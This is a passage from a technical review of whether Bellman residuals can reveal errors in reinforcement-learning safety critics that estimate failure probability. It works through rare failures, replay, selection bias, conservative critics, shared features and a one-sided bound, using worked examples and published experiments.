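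Over ten runs of each method, the Bellman error, measured as the mean squared error between estimates and targets on the recorded transitions, was 0.00014 for residual minimisation and 0.209 for fitted evaluation, about 1,500 times as high. But the average value errors over all combinations, 7.38 for residual minimisation and 7.31 for fitted evaluation, did not differ significantly.

This experiment provides limited evidence because more than 99% of the combinations used to compute the value error were missing from the data. It mainly measures how well the networks extrapolate, and neither method extrapolated well. Its targets also use the best next action rather than the action a given policy would take. Because productivity is random, the reported Bellman error also includes variance from sampled transitions.

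*Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to create larger tasks with known optimal values. The method is to choose the optimal values first and then construct dynamics and costs that make them optimal. The learning algorithm never sees these values. The paper includes the Bellman residual among the measures for such tasks, but its main comparisons use the extra cost of the learned policies rather than the accuracy of critics.

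A similar construction would be possible for failure probabilities, and the corridor is a simple case of it. A designer could choose a probability for each state and then set the transitions so that each state's probability equals the average of its successors'. If every episode ends, and the values are 1 in failure states and 0 after a safe exit, the chosen probabilities are the true failure probabilities.

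### Evidence from safety critics

No published experiment appears to compare Bellman residuals with value errors for a learned critic that estimates failure probability. Studies from 2026 on safety critics measure parts of this comparison.

*Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closest to testing this. It compares estimates from a discounted Bellman equation with the true probability that an agent reaches its goal without failing first. A correction factor made the estimates much less conservative. The comparison measures the bias from discounting, not the Bellman residual.

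Two studies check learned values against known solutions, but the values are safety margins (distances to failure) rather than failure probabilities. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) measures a critic's mean squared error and how often it wrongly classifies states as safe or unsafe. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) reports a "ground-truth residual error", which is a value error because it measures the difference from the true value.

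*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures Bellman residuals for a critic that predicts future safety costs. The tests used 50 tasks per environment, all different from the training tasks. In three environments, a more pessimistic version of the critic had smaller residuals or met a one-sided Bellman condition more often. The study also reports next-state prediction errors and the critic's sensitivity to small changes. None of these measures, including the residuals, shows whether the predicted costs are correct.

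The test in *BCPPO* (2026) could be adapted to fill this gap. It recorded 300 complete episodes, with about 224,000 transitions, and compared a cost critic's estimates with the discounted costs that followed. Disagreement among several critics had a rank correlation of −0.03 with the size of the error, and it identified the worst 10% of errors hardly better than chance. The same test could be run with the Bellman residual in place of disagreement and failures in place of costs. But each episode either fails or doesn't, so a correct estimate of 0.10 would appear to be wrong by 0.10 or 0.90. To measure the value error itself, the experimenters would have to restart the simulator many times from the same state and count the failures.

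## What happens to the check when failures become rare?

If the data contain no failures, a critic that outputs 0 in every state has a residual of exactly zero on those data, no matter how high the true risk is.

A few failures barely change this. If one transition in 100,000 leads to failure, the all-zero critic has a TD error of −1 on that transition and 0 on all the others, so its mean squared TD error is 0.00001. The correct critic in the corridor has a mean squared TD error ten times as high.

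Comparing critics on the same task helps less as failures become rarer. Suppose every episode starts in the same state, with failure probability $p$ and no discounting. The all-zero critic's squared TD errors then add up to $p$ per episode on average, because only failures contribute. The correct critic's average total is $p(1-p)$, the variance of the outcome. From position 50 in the corridor, the totals are 0.5 and 0.25, so the correct critic does clearly better. With a failure probability of 0.1%, the totals are nearly equal, at 0.001 and 0.000999.

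The residual has no variance term, but it can also be tiny. If a drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crashing at every step, the all-zero critic's residual is −0.00001 throughout the flight, even though the probability of a crash over 10,000 steps is about 9.5%.

In the corridor, only a step from position 1 can end in failure. If the data contain no steps from there, a critic is perfectly consistent with them whenever its estimates follow a straight line from some value $v$ at position 1 to 0 at position 100. The all-zero critic ($v = 0$), the halving critic ($v = 0.495$) and the correct critic ($v = 0.99$) all meet this condition, so data from the other 98 positions can't distinguish them. This is a case of a result that Fujimoto and colleagues proved for missing transitions.

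### The safety paradox

Safety training is meant to make failures rare, so it removes the data most needed to train the critic. *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration* (Yang, Teh and colleagues, 2026) calls this the safety paradox. A safer policy produces fewer violations, so the critic becomes less accurate, and the policy trained with it becomes less safe.

Their critic estimates the constraint decay function, which for random systems is the discounted failure value $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^N]$, with $N$ the number of steps until the first violation. In their analysis, an engineer estimates it by Monte Carlo, averaging $\gamma^N$ over $K$ independent runs from the same state. If $N$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected relative error is at most

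$$\frac{|\ln\gamma|\,\sigma}{\sqrt K} + \frac{(\ln\gamma)^2\,\sigma^2}{\gamma^{\mu}}.$$

The bound grows with both the average time to violation and its variance. A safer policy clearly raises the average. Yang and colleagues proved that it also raises the variance, or at least does not lower it, under these assumptions:

- A continuous function measures the distance to violation, and one step can change that distance only by a limited amount.
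- Far from a violation, the time the agent takes to get one stage closer is only weakly correlated with the time it takes afterwards.
- Under both policies, each step has at least a 50% chance of bringing the agent closer to violation. The safer policy is the one with the lower chance.

The first theorem also assumes that $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are finite wherever a violation is possible. From any such state, a violation must then happen eventually, so the undiscounted failure probability is 1. The theorems therefore describe how well an engineer can estimate the time until an agent fails. They do not cover the corridor, where the walker can exit safely, or a policy that usually moves away from danger.

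A growing upper bound does not prove that the error itself grows. To compare the two, take a walker who starts ten steps from failure, has no safe exit, and steps towards failure with a probability of 60% or, under a safer policy, 55%. Yang and colleagues use a similar random walk as an illustration, although they multiply the variance by the square of the distance when it should be the distance itself. With the correct variance, $\gamma = 0.97$ and 100 runs, the results are:

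| | 60% towards failure | 55% towards failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps to failure | 50 | 100 |
| True discounted value | 0.304 | 0.187 |
| Standard error of the estimate | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Standard error relative to the true value | 6% | 10% |
| Upper bound on the expected relative error | 520% | 19,300% |

The relative error rises, but far less than the bound does, and the absolute error stays about the same. The second term of the bound doesn't depend on $K$, so the bound remains large even with unlimited runs, when the actual error would be zero.

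### Why bootstrapping can need fewer failures

The proof covers only Monte Carlo estimates, although most safety critics learn by bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues argue but do not prove that the larger variance carries over to bootstrapped targets. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) proves that bootstrapping can do much better than Monte Carlo when the event is rare.

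One method estimates the transition probabilities from recorded steps and then solves the recursion with those estimates. In one experiment, an agent moves between neighbouring positions on a line of $n$ positions and tends to linger near the middle and the two ends. The goal is to estimate the chance that it reaches one end before the other. If that end is a failure and the other a safe exit, this chance is the undiscounted failure probability.

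For some starting positions, the failure probability shrinks exponentially as the line gets longer, and Monte Carlo needs exponentially more data to maintain the same relative accuracy. The bootstrapping method needs at most on the order of $n^3$ observed steps, because a rare failure here is a long series of fairly common steps. The chance of moving to a given neighbour is at least 13% at every position between the ends, so short recordings are enough to estimate the chance of each move, and the recursion combines these estimates into a failure probability.

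This advantage depends on where the recordings start. The errors stayed small when Cheng and Weare chose the starting positions evenly, but grew exponentially with $n$ when they chose them in proportion to how often the agent visits each position. In the second case, the method usually failed to produce an estimate with 80 positions. A log from a safe policy is closer to this second case, because it contains few steps from states near failure. The proof also requires a path of common steps to every state, so it does not cover a failure caused by a single rare event, such as a burst tyre.

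### A second policy that seeks violations

To keep failures in the data, Yang and colleagues train a second policy, called the dual policy, to violate the constraint as soon and as often as possible. It has its own critic and a limit on how far its action probabilities may diverge from those of the main policy. When the main critic classifies more than 95% of recent samples as safe, the dual policy starts to collect half of the data, while the total number of samples stays the same.

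These data contain more failures than the main policy would produce, so the algorithm weights them. For each action from the start of the episode to a given state, it divides the main policy's probability of that action by the dual policy's. The state's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose a dual walker in the corridor steps left with a probability of 75% instead of 50%. Ten left steps in a row, from position 10 to failure, get a weight of $(0.5/0.75)^{10} \approx 0.017$, so about 58 such runs count as much as one ordinary run. Over long episodes these products can become too small to be useful, so the two policies have to stay similar. The weights are also approximate, because the algorithm uses only the path that led to a state and ignores other paths to it.

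With the same weights, failures would again barely affect the average residual, because the weights restore the main policy's frequencies. A more useful check groups the transitions by how close they are to failure and examines each group separately. The dual policy then supplies enough steps from position 1 to reveal the halving critic's residual of −0.25.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated navigation and locomotion tasks from Safety-Gymnasium. Without the dual policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly every task by the end of training. With it, their share was about ten times as high in most tasks. The table gives the average number of violating steps and the average return (total reward) per episode over the last 10% of training.

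| Task | Violating steps without dual policy | Violating steps with dual policy | Return without | Return with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| PointPush | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| HalfCheetahVelocity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2,809 | 2,832 |
| Walker2dVelocity | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| HumanoidVelocity | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |
| SafetyHopper | 2.23 | 0.33 | 2,948 | 3,119 |

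Each result averages only five training runs, and on PointPush the variation between runs was larger than the improvement. Across all 14 tasks, the method had the lowest average violation rate of the nine algorithms compared, and its average return was nearly tied for the highest.

They also measured value errors on 100,000 states in each of four navigation tasks, using the discounted outcomes of recorded trajectories as the true values. The errors clustered tightly around zero with the dual policy and were much more spread out without it. This is good evidence that recording more violations made the critic more accurate. They did not measure residuals, so the experiment does not show whether a Bellman check would have detected the less accurate critic.

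Too much data from the dual policy increased safety violations. In tests on eight tasks, activating it when only half of the samples looked safe raised the average violation score from 0.003 to 0.020. Doubling the permitted divergence between the policies raised the score to 0.060. Most of both increases came from one task, in which a simulated car pushes a box. The method is also meant for training in simulation, where a deliberate crash does no real damage.

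### How a filter changes its own data

A critic used as a filter can leave the log without failures even if the task policy never improves. Suppose the filter in the corridor uses the correct critic and a 25% threshold at every step. It blocks the step from position 75 to position 74 and makes the walker step right instead. A walker who starts at 75 or above always exits safely, and the log contains only positions 75 to 99.

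If an engineer retrains the critic on this log, the all-zero critic has no residuals, and it is correct for the filtered walker, who never fails. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a critic estimates the value of the policy and filter together if it is trained on the actions that the filter let through or substituted. But the filter needs an estimate of the failure probability if it allows the step to position 74. If the retrained critic outputs 0 there too, the filter allows that step and every step after it, and a walker at position 75 again has a 25% chance of failing.

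The log can also be misleading if it stores the action that the policy proposed instead of the one the agent carried out. At position 75, it would show a step left leading to position 76. A critic trained on this log learns that stepping left is safe, and a residual computed from the same log doesn't reveal the mistake.

False alarms are particularly hard to correct. If the critic assigns a high risk to a harmless action, the filter blocks it, and nobody observes that it would have been safe. If the critic underestimates the risk, the filter allows the action, and the resulting failures can correct the estimate.

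Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, observed a related problem with a robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets. They trained a safety margin critic on data from a cautious safety policy, but the filter used it to judge the actions of a task-oriented policy. The robot moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials. When half of the training trajectories came from a task policy, it moved more smoothly and spilled less often. *CrossSafe* keeps unfiltered data more simply, by switching the filter off in one of every five training episodes, but on a physical robot this means accepting some failures that the filter would otherwise prevent.

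### Replaying old failures and producing new ones

Even failures that the agent has experienced can disappear from training, because most algorithms draw their training examples from a replay buffer, a limited memory of recent transitions. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this in its simplest task, where a player earns more reward higher up a hill but dies by stepping over the edge. The agent soon learned to avoid the edge, but once the failures had dropped out of the buffer, it drifted back to always moving towards it. In *Trial without Error* (2017), an agent's probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 30%, even after it had mastered the game Pong.

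One remedy is to replay transitions with large TD errors more often, a method introduced in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015). If the memory contains a failure, the all-zero critic has a TD error of −1 on that transition, which gives it the highest priority. If the memory contains no failures, every TD error is zero and there is nothing to prioritise. Schaul and colleagues state that they take the contents of the memory as given. A memory of one million transitions holds about ten failures if one step in 100,000 fails, but has a 90% chance of holding none if the rate is one in 10 million.

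Replaying by TD error can also distort the estimate. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing at the next step and is safe otherwise. If the algorithm replays each transition in proportion to the size of its TD error, the critic's estimate settles at about 9%, because the rare failures have larger errors. Schaul and colleagues correct this with weights that reduce the influence of frequently replayed transitions, but they apply the full correction only at the end of training. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) adds that a large TD error may reflect unavoidable randomness instead of something the critic can still learn.

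Another approach is to store failures separately so that they never drop out. Lipton and colleagues trained a separate network to predict imminent failure, drawing half of its examples from states shortly before a failure. On the hill, the agents eventually stopped dying, whereas replaying the catastrophic states more often had not helped. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, also draw a fixed share of examples from a buffer of unsafe transitions, and argue that this helps keep the critic calibrated. Without a correction, however, a fixed share inflates the estimates. If one state in 1,000 is dangerous but half of the training examples are, a classifier that fits those examples perfectly will score a state with a 1% risk at about 91%.

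These replay methods can only reuse failures the agent has already experienced. Getting new ones requires changing how the agent collects data. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning* (2018), some simulated episodes began from the same states as earlier episodes that had ended in a crash. The agent became more cautious, but its average reward did not improve. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead trains a sampling policy that makes failures more common, then weights the results to recover the original failure probability. *FIRE* (2022), which deals with failures in computer networks, raises the failure rate directly in simulation. If the real rate is one in 100,000 and the simulated rate is one in 100, each failure's TD error is multiplied by 1/1,000.

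These methods can find failures that appear in no log, but only ones that the simulator can produce. The dual policy also has to stay close to the main policy, so it tends to find failures near states that the main policy already visits.

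## Which training biases leave the residual low?

Even when the data contain many failures, the training method can bias a critic's estimates upward or downward. The residual often stays low despite this bias because training changes a state's estimate and its target together.

### How bootstrapping copies an error

Suppose a robot crosses five stepping stones, A to E, in order. Only E is slippery, and 40% of the robots that step on it fall, so the failure probability is 0.40 on every stone. The critic is initially correct on A to D but estimates 0.10 on E, because the training data contain no steps from E. Each update sets the estimate for each stone from A to D to the previous estimate for the next stone.

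| | A | B | C | D | E | Nonzero residual in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | +0.30 at D |
| After 1 update | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.30 at C |
| After 2 updates | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.30 at B |
| After 3 updates | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | +0.30 at A |
| After 4 updates | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | None |

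The estimate for D is correct, but the positive residual there makes it look too high. Training therefore lowers it to match the wrong estimate, and the residual disappears once every estimate is wrong.

A copied error keeps its sign, so if the critic underestimates the failure probability of a late state, earlier states also look safer than they are. Discounting multiplies the error by $\gamma$ at each step. If a state has several possible successors, the error copied to it is the average of their errors, weighted by their probabilities.

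If the data do include steps from E, the residual there is −0.30 at the start. The first update corrects the estimate at E but copies the old value of 0.10 to D. The wrong value then moves back one stone per update, with the correct value one stone behind it. Stone A, where the robot starts, is correct until the fourth update, when it drops to 0.10, and it recovers at the fifth. The error shows up in the residual only at the stones next to it, so an engineer who checked only E would find nothing wrong after the first update.

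### Choosing the lowest of several noisy estimates

Some critics use the lowest failure estimate among the next actions as their target, assuming the agent will choose the safest action. If the estimates contain random errors, the lowest is likely to have a negative error, so the target tends to understate the probability of failure. The same effect is well known for rewards, where picking the highest of several noisy estimates leads an agent to overestimate its reward.

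Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, state the effect as an inequality. If $Q(a)$ is the true value of action $a$ and $\epsilon_a$ is an error with mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_a \left(Q(a) + \epsilon_a\right)\right] \le \min_a Q(a).$$

For example, suppose each of ten actions has a 0.10 probability of leading to failure. For each action, the critic's estimate is either 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability and independently of the others. The lowest estimate is 0.15 only if all ten errors are positive, which happens with probability 1 in 1,024. Otherwise it is 0.05, half the true risk. With only two actions, the lowest estimate would average 0.075.

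The bias grows if the agent faces several such choices in a row. Suppose each of ten actions in an earlier state leads to a state like the one just described. Each action's true failure probability is also 0.10, but its target is almost always 0.05. If the network's estimates are again off by 0.05 in either direction, they are 0 or 0.10, and the lowest is almost always 0, even though the true probability is 0.10.

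The residuals in the earlier state, measured against those targets, are +0.05 or −0.05 and average zero. Their size shows that the estimates are noisy, but not that the targets are too low. A network that fitted the targets perfectly would have zero residuals and still underestimate the risk by half.

A filter also selects among noisy estimates, even if the critic's training target involves no minimum. With a threshold of 0.08, a correct critic would block all ten actions in the example, but the noisy critic lets about five through, each with an estimate of 0.05. When no sampled action passes the threshold, Srinivasan and colleagues execute the action with the lowest estimate, whose estimate is also the most likely to be too low.

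Gao and colleagues looked for this bias in two common methods for training agents under a safety limit. Their critics predict a discounted sum of costs rather than a failure probability. To find the true values, they averaged the costs over 1,000 episodes with the current policy. Both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training across several simulated tasks.

This comparison measures the value error directly, so it is strong evidence that the underestimate exists. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because a critic that lags behind a changing policy can also underestimate. Gao and colleagues argue that the bias reinforces itself because the agent picks actions whose cost the critic underestimates, and the Bellman equation then passes those estimates on to earlier states.

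### Taking the larger of two critics

A common remedy for overestimated rewards is to train two critics and use the lower estimate, as in the algorithm TD3. For failure probability, the equivalent is to use the higher estimate.

In the example with ten actions, suppose the policy picks the action with the lowest estimate from one critic, and a second critic has independent errors of the same size. The first critic's estimate for that action is almost always 0.05. The second critic's estimate is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, so the higher of the two estimates averages 0.10, which is correct.

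The order of the two operations matters. If the algorithm instead takes the higher of the two critics' estimates for each action and then the lowest of the ten results, it still gets 0.05 about 94% of the time, because both critics need to be too low on only one action.

Taking the higher of two critics' estimates also depends on their errors being independent. Two networks trained on the same data towards the same targets tend to make similar mistakes, and if their errors are identical, the second critic adds nothing. With only one possible action, there is no selection bias to correct, and the higher estimate is too high, averaging 0.125. Both critics can fit their shared target in all these cases, so the residual does not show whether the correction was too weak, too strong or about right.

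Gao and colleagues report that a TD3-style cost critic corrected the underestimate less accurately than their own method, MICE. MICE stores recent unsafe states and adds an extra cost to states that resemble them. It adjusts this extra cost according to the critic's current error, which it estimates from the costs observed along sampled trajectories. The correction therefore depends on observed outcomes and could not have come from Bellman consistency.

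In the MICE paper's tests, the method brought the average error close to zero and reduced violations of the safety limit. Replacing its targeted extra cost with a constant that raised all the estimates worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

### Deliberate overestimation

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to err on the side of caution. They adapted a method that keeps reward estimates low and reversed its sign. The critic minimises

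$$\alpha\left(-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\left[\hat Q(s,a)\right]\right) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\hat Q(s,a) - \text{target}\right)^2\right],$$

where $D$ is the recorded data. The squared difference is the usual training loss. The terms multiplied by $\alpha$ raise the estimates for actions that the current policy would choose and lower the estimates for recorded actions.

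If the critic can assign a separate value to every state and action, setting the derivative to zero shows how far each estimate moves:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \text{target} + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_D(a \mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a \mid s)$ is the share of action $a$ among the recorded actions in that state. Suppose two actions have a correct target of 0.10 and appear equally often in the data, but the current policy chooses the left one 80% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimate is 0.13 for left and 0.07 for right.

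These average 0.118 when weighted by how often the policy chooses each action, so the critic overestimates the policy's risk, as intended. But it underestimates the risk of going right, which matters because a filter checks each action separately. Bharadhwaj and colleagues mainly used $\alpha = 0.5$, which would make the shifts ten times as large, and found nearly the same performance with 0.05 and 5.

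Whether an engineer can detect this bias from the residual depends on how they average it. In the example, the two residuals are +0.03 and −0.03. They cancel exactly when averaged over the recorded actions, but average +0.018 over the policy's choices. The cancellation happens in every state because the shifts always sum to zero when weighted by how often each action appears in the data. Even with the policy's average, the engineer can't tell from the residual whether the bias is a deliberate margin or a fault.

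If the policy matches the data, the shift is zero for every action and the critic has no safety margin at all. This makes the theoretical guarantee hard to satisfy, because the method also limits how much the policy changes at each update. With high probability, Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove, the new policy's failure probability is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right).$$

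Here $\chi$ is the failure probability the designer allows, and $\zeta$ is the sampling error in measuring the old policy's failure rate. $\delta$ is the limit on each policy change, and $\epsilon_C$ is the most one step of the new policy can change the risk in any state. $\Delta$ is the average amount by which the critic overstates the extra risk of the new policy's actions.

The failure probability stays below $\chi$ only if $\Delta$ is large enough to cancel the other terms. With the paper's settings, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, and its worst-case value of 2 for $\epsilon_C$, the fraction inside the brackets is about 28. $\Delta$ would have to be even larger, which is impossible because the critic's estimates are at most 1. If one step of the new policy never changed the risk by more than one percentage point, a $\Delta$ of about 0.14 would be enough. The guarantee therefore depends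 on how much one step can change the risk, which nobody measured.

The method's filter also requires more precision than a trained network can provide. Its threshold is $(1-\gamma)$ times the gap between the allowed failure probability and the failure rate in the previous round of training. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 3% limit and a 1% failure rate give a threshold of 0.0002. If the failure rate exceeds 3%, the threshold is negative and no valid probability can pass. The algorithm draws up to 100 actions and, if none passes, executes the one with the lowest estimate, which reintroduces the selection bias.

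In experiments on simulated navigation, pushing and walking tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe methods, with similar or better task rewards. Some failures occurred even when the allowed failure probability was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute these mainly to critic errors early in training and acknowledge that the guarantee does not hold then. They measured how often the agent failed, which does not show whether the critic overestimated the probability of failure.

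### The cost of too much caution

*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) found that a conservative critic can obscure the difference between dangerous and harmless states. The study mapped predicted costs around a simulated car that had to reach a goal among 20 hazards. A standard critic underestimated the costs at the edges of the hazards, while a conservative critic predicted high costs almost everywhere.

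The standard critic's map reproduced the true changes in cost from place to place more accurately than the conservative critic's, with a mean squared error of 0.58 compared with 1.95. Adding the same amount to every estimate would not affect this error, so the conservative critic must have distorted the shape of the map as well as its level.

Their alternative had an error of 0.10. It applies the penalty most strongly where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is above average, and it moves the most uncertain estimates towards a weighted average of the costs of similar recorded actions. However, with the penalty's sign as printed, the loss lowers the estimates for random alternative actions and raises those for recorded ones, which is the opposite of what the text describes.

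The next table shows the average cost per episode in ten test runs after training. In brackets is the share of runs in which the car completed the task.

| Task | Cost limit | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1 | 4.8 (100%) | 2.0 (100%) | 0.7 (100%) |
| CarGoal2 | 5 | 31.2 (100%) | 27.0 (100%) | 20.3 (100%) |
| CarButton1 | 5 | 0.0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 (100%) |
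| CarButton2 | 5 | 0.0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 (100%) |

The uncertainty-weighted critic let the car finish every task, but it met the cost limit on only one of the four. On CarButton1, its average cost was twice that of the conservative critic. Costs varied so much between runs that ten runs are too few to tell which critic is safer. On CarButton2, the standard critic had zero cost, but the car completed no tasks, so a low cost alone is not evidence of a good critic.

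Another option is to keep caution separate from the best estimate. Ju and colleagues' critic outputs a deliberately conservative probability of staying safe over a fixed number of steps. It also outputs a separate measure of its uncertainty, which can control how strongly the filter intervenes.

### When states share an estimate

A neural network computes features of a state, such as distance to an obstacle, and bases its estimate on them, so states with similar features get similar estimates even if their true risks are very different. In an example from Sue and colleagues, a car travelling at 80 km/h one metre from the kerb will hit it however hard the driver brakes, while a car parked in the same place is safe. A network that largely ignores speed will give the two cars nearly the same estimate.

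Sue and colleagues tune their filter's threshold to allow for an inexact critic. They argue that if the learned values are close to the correct ones, some threshold should separate recoverable states from doomed ones. But no threshold can separate two states that have the same estimate.

Shared features also limit what training can correct. In the simplest case, the estimate is a weighted sum of a list of features $\phi(s)$, and training adjusts only the weights. If $d(s)$ is the share of the data that comes from state $s$, the usual bootstrapped training can settle when

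$$\sum_s d(s)\,\phi(s)\,\delta(s) = 0.$$

The projected Bellman error measures how far a critic is from meeting this condition. It counts only the part of the residual that a change in the weights could correct, so it can be zero even when the residual is not.

For example, suppose a critic's only input is whether the walker is in the left third of the corridor (positions 1 to 33), the middle third (34 to 66) or the right third (67 to 99), so it has one estimate for each third. The projected Bellman error is zero if the residuals average zero within each third. With equal weight on every position, the only solution is 0.75 on the left, 0.50 in the middle and 0.25 on the right.

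The ordinary residual is −0.125 at the first position of each third (1, 34 and 67) and +0.125 at the last (33, 66 and 99). It is zero at the other 93 positions, where the neighbouring estimates are identical. The mean absolute residual is only 0.008, but the critic estimates a risk of 75% at position 1, where the true risk is 99%, and 25% at position 99, where it is 1%.

The true averages for the three thirds are 0.83, 0.50 and 0.17. A critic with these values would be more accurate, but its projected error would not be zero, and further training would move it away from them.

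The solution also depends on how often each position appears in the data. If steps from position 1 are ten times rarer than those from any other position, the estimates that make the projected error zero fall to 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08. At position 30, the critic estimates 23% instead of 70%. The residual at position 1 is −0.38, but its weight is so small that the small positive residual at position 33 balances it. Rare failures therefore lower every estimate in the corridor, even though the log contains steps from every position.

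An engineer can estimate the projected error from ordinary logs, without a second sampled next state for each state, because the estimate averages signed TD errors instead of squaring each one. The engineer can use it to check whether training has settled, but not to detect errors caused by the features themselves. In a neural network, the features also change during training, so the projected error only accounts for small adjustments around the current network.

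### Smoothing the edge of danger

Feature sharing matters most where risk changes abruptly. Suppose a car is driving towards a cliff and, past a certain point, can no longer stop in time. Under maximum braking, the true failure probability jumps from 0 to 1 at that point. A smooth network might instead raise its estimate steadily from 0 at one metre before the point to 1 at one metre after it.

This critic overestimates the risk just before the point of no return and underestimates it just after. If the car takes 100 steps to cover the first metre past that point, each step has a residual of only −0.005. These residuals add up to −0.50, the critic's full error at the point of no return.

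A filter with a 25% threshold would still intervene in time, half a metre before the point of no return. But if most of the data come from safe driving, training may shift the whole rise in estimated failure probability towards the cliff. If the estimate starts to rise only at the point of no return and reaches 1 two metres later, the filter intervenes half a metre too late. The residuals are about the same size in both cases, but only the first filter prevents the crash.

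The same problem arises in states unlike any in the data, where the network extrapolates from familiar ones. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters* (2025) warns that filters built on a learned model of the environment can confidently classify risky, unfamiliar situations as safe. It proposes treating high uncertainty in the model's predictions as a possible hazard and steering the robot away from it. The residual does not measure this uncertainty, since a wrong estimate can agree perfectly with a wrong prediction of the next state.

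### The accuracy assumption behind a safety lemma

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a policy restricted to actions with an estimate of at most $\varepsilon$ has a discounted failure value of at most $\varepsilon$. The proof assumes that the pre-trained critic gives the true value for every state and action it has experienced. They say they need this assumption only for the analysis, not for their experiments.

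With a perfectly accurate critic, the lemma follows almost immediately. The value of a state is the average value of the actions that the policy takes there, so if none of those values exceeds $\varepsilon$, neither does the average. If the critic underestimates the values of some allowed actions by up to $\eta$, the same argument gives a limit of $\varepsilon + \eta$, but training does not reveal how large $\eta$ is.

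Their strong discounting makes the assumption easier to check. The default discount factor was 0.7, with a threshold of 0.1. If the residual is at most 0.01 everywhere, the critic is within about 0.033 of the true discounted failure value. But with this discount factor, the filter can allow a very dangerous policy even if the critic is exact. If every action has a 4% chance of causing failure at the next step, the discounted failure value is 0.085 in every state. This is below the threshold, so the filter allows every action, even though the agent has a 98% chance of failing within 100 steps.

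Srinivasan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any action that can cause immediate failure does so with a probability above $\varepsilon$. Their proof then treats the discounted value of such an action as above $\varepsilon$ too, which it isn't necessarily. For example, an action with a 12% chance of immediate failure and no later risk has a value of 0.084 and passes the filter. The proof also requires at least one allowed action in every state that the agent reaches, as they acknowledge in the appendix.

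The experiments also depart from the lemma by using actions drawn from the unfiltered policy in the training targets, because the early critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions. These targets tend to overestimate the risk of the filtered policy. A residual computed with the same targets would not show this bias, because it measures consistency with the unfiltered policy.

In some of the tests, the task also changed after pre-training. For one walking robot, foot friction increased by 25%, so a critic that was exact before the change could be wrong afterwards, even though its residuals on the old data would still be zero.

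The filter nevertheless worked well in simulation. When the walking robot had to learn to move faster, it fell in about 5% of cases during learning, and about three times as often without the safety critic. In the navigation task, the agent took a long detour around two lava pits with a threshold of 0.05, but crossed the narrow bridge between them with a threshold of 0.2. The critic evidently estimated a higher risk for the bridge than for the detour, but this comparison does not test whether a crossing with an estimated risk of 20% fails one time in five.

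## When does a one-sided Bellman check bound the failure probability?

The safety lemma of Srinivasan and colleagues assumes that the critic is exactly right. For an upper bound on the failure probability, it is enough that the critic never makes a state look safer than its successors imply, so only negative residuals can break the bound, however large the positive ones are.

### The upper bound

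Suppose a critic meets three conditions:

- Its estimate is never negative.
- Its estimate is at least 1 in every failure state.
- In every state where the episode continues, $\hat p(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat p(s')]$, so the residual is zero or positive.

Every estimate is then at least as large as the true failure probability. To see why, follow the agent from $s$ for $n$ steps, stopping early if the episode ends. By the third condition, the expected estimate after one step is at most $\hat p(s)$. The same condition applies wherever the agent has arrived, so the expected estimate cannot rise at the second step either, or at any later one. After $n$ steps, some of the possible futures have ended in failure, where the estimate is at least 1. In all the others it is at least 0. The expected estimate is therefore at least the probability of having failed:

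$$\Pr(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps} \mid s) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\hat p(s_n)] \;\le\; \hat p(s).$$

This holds for every $n$, so it also holds for failure at any time.

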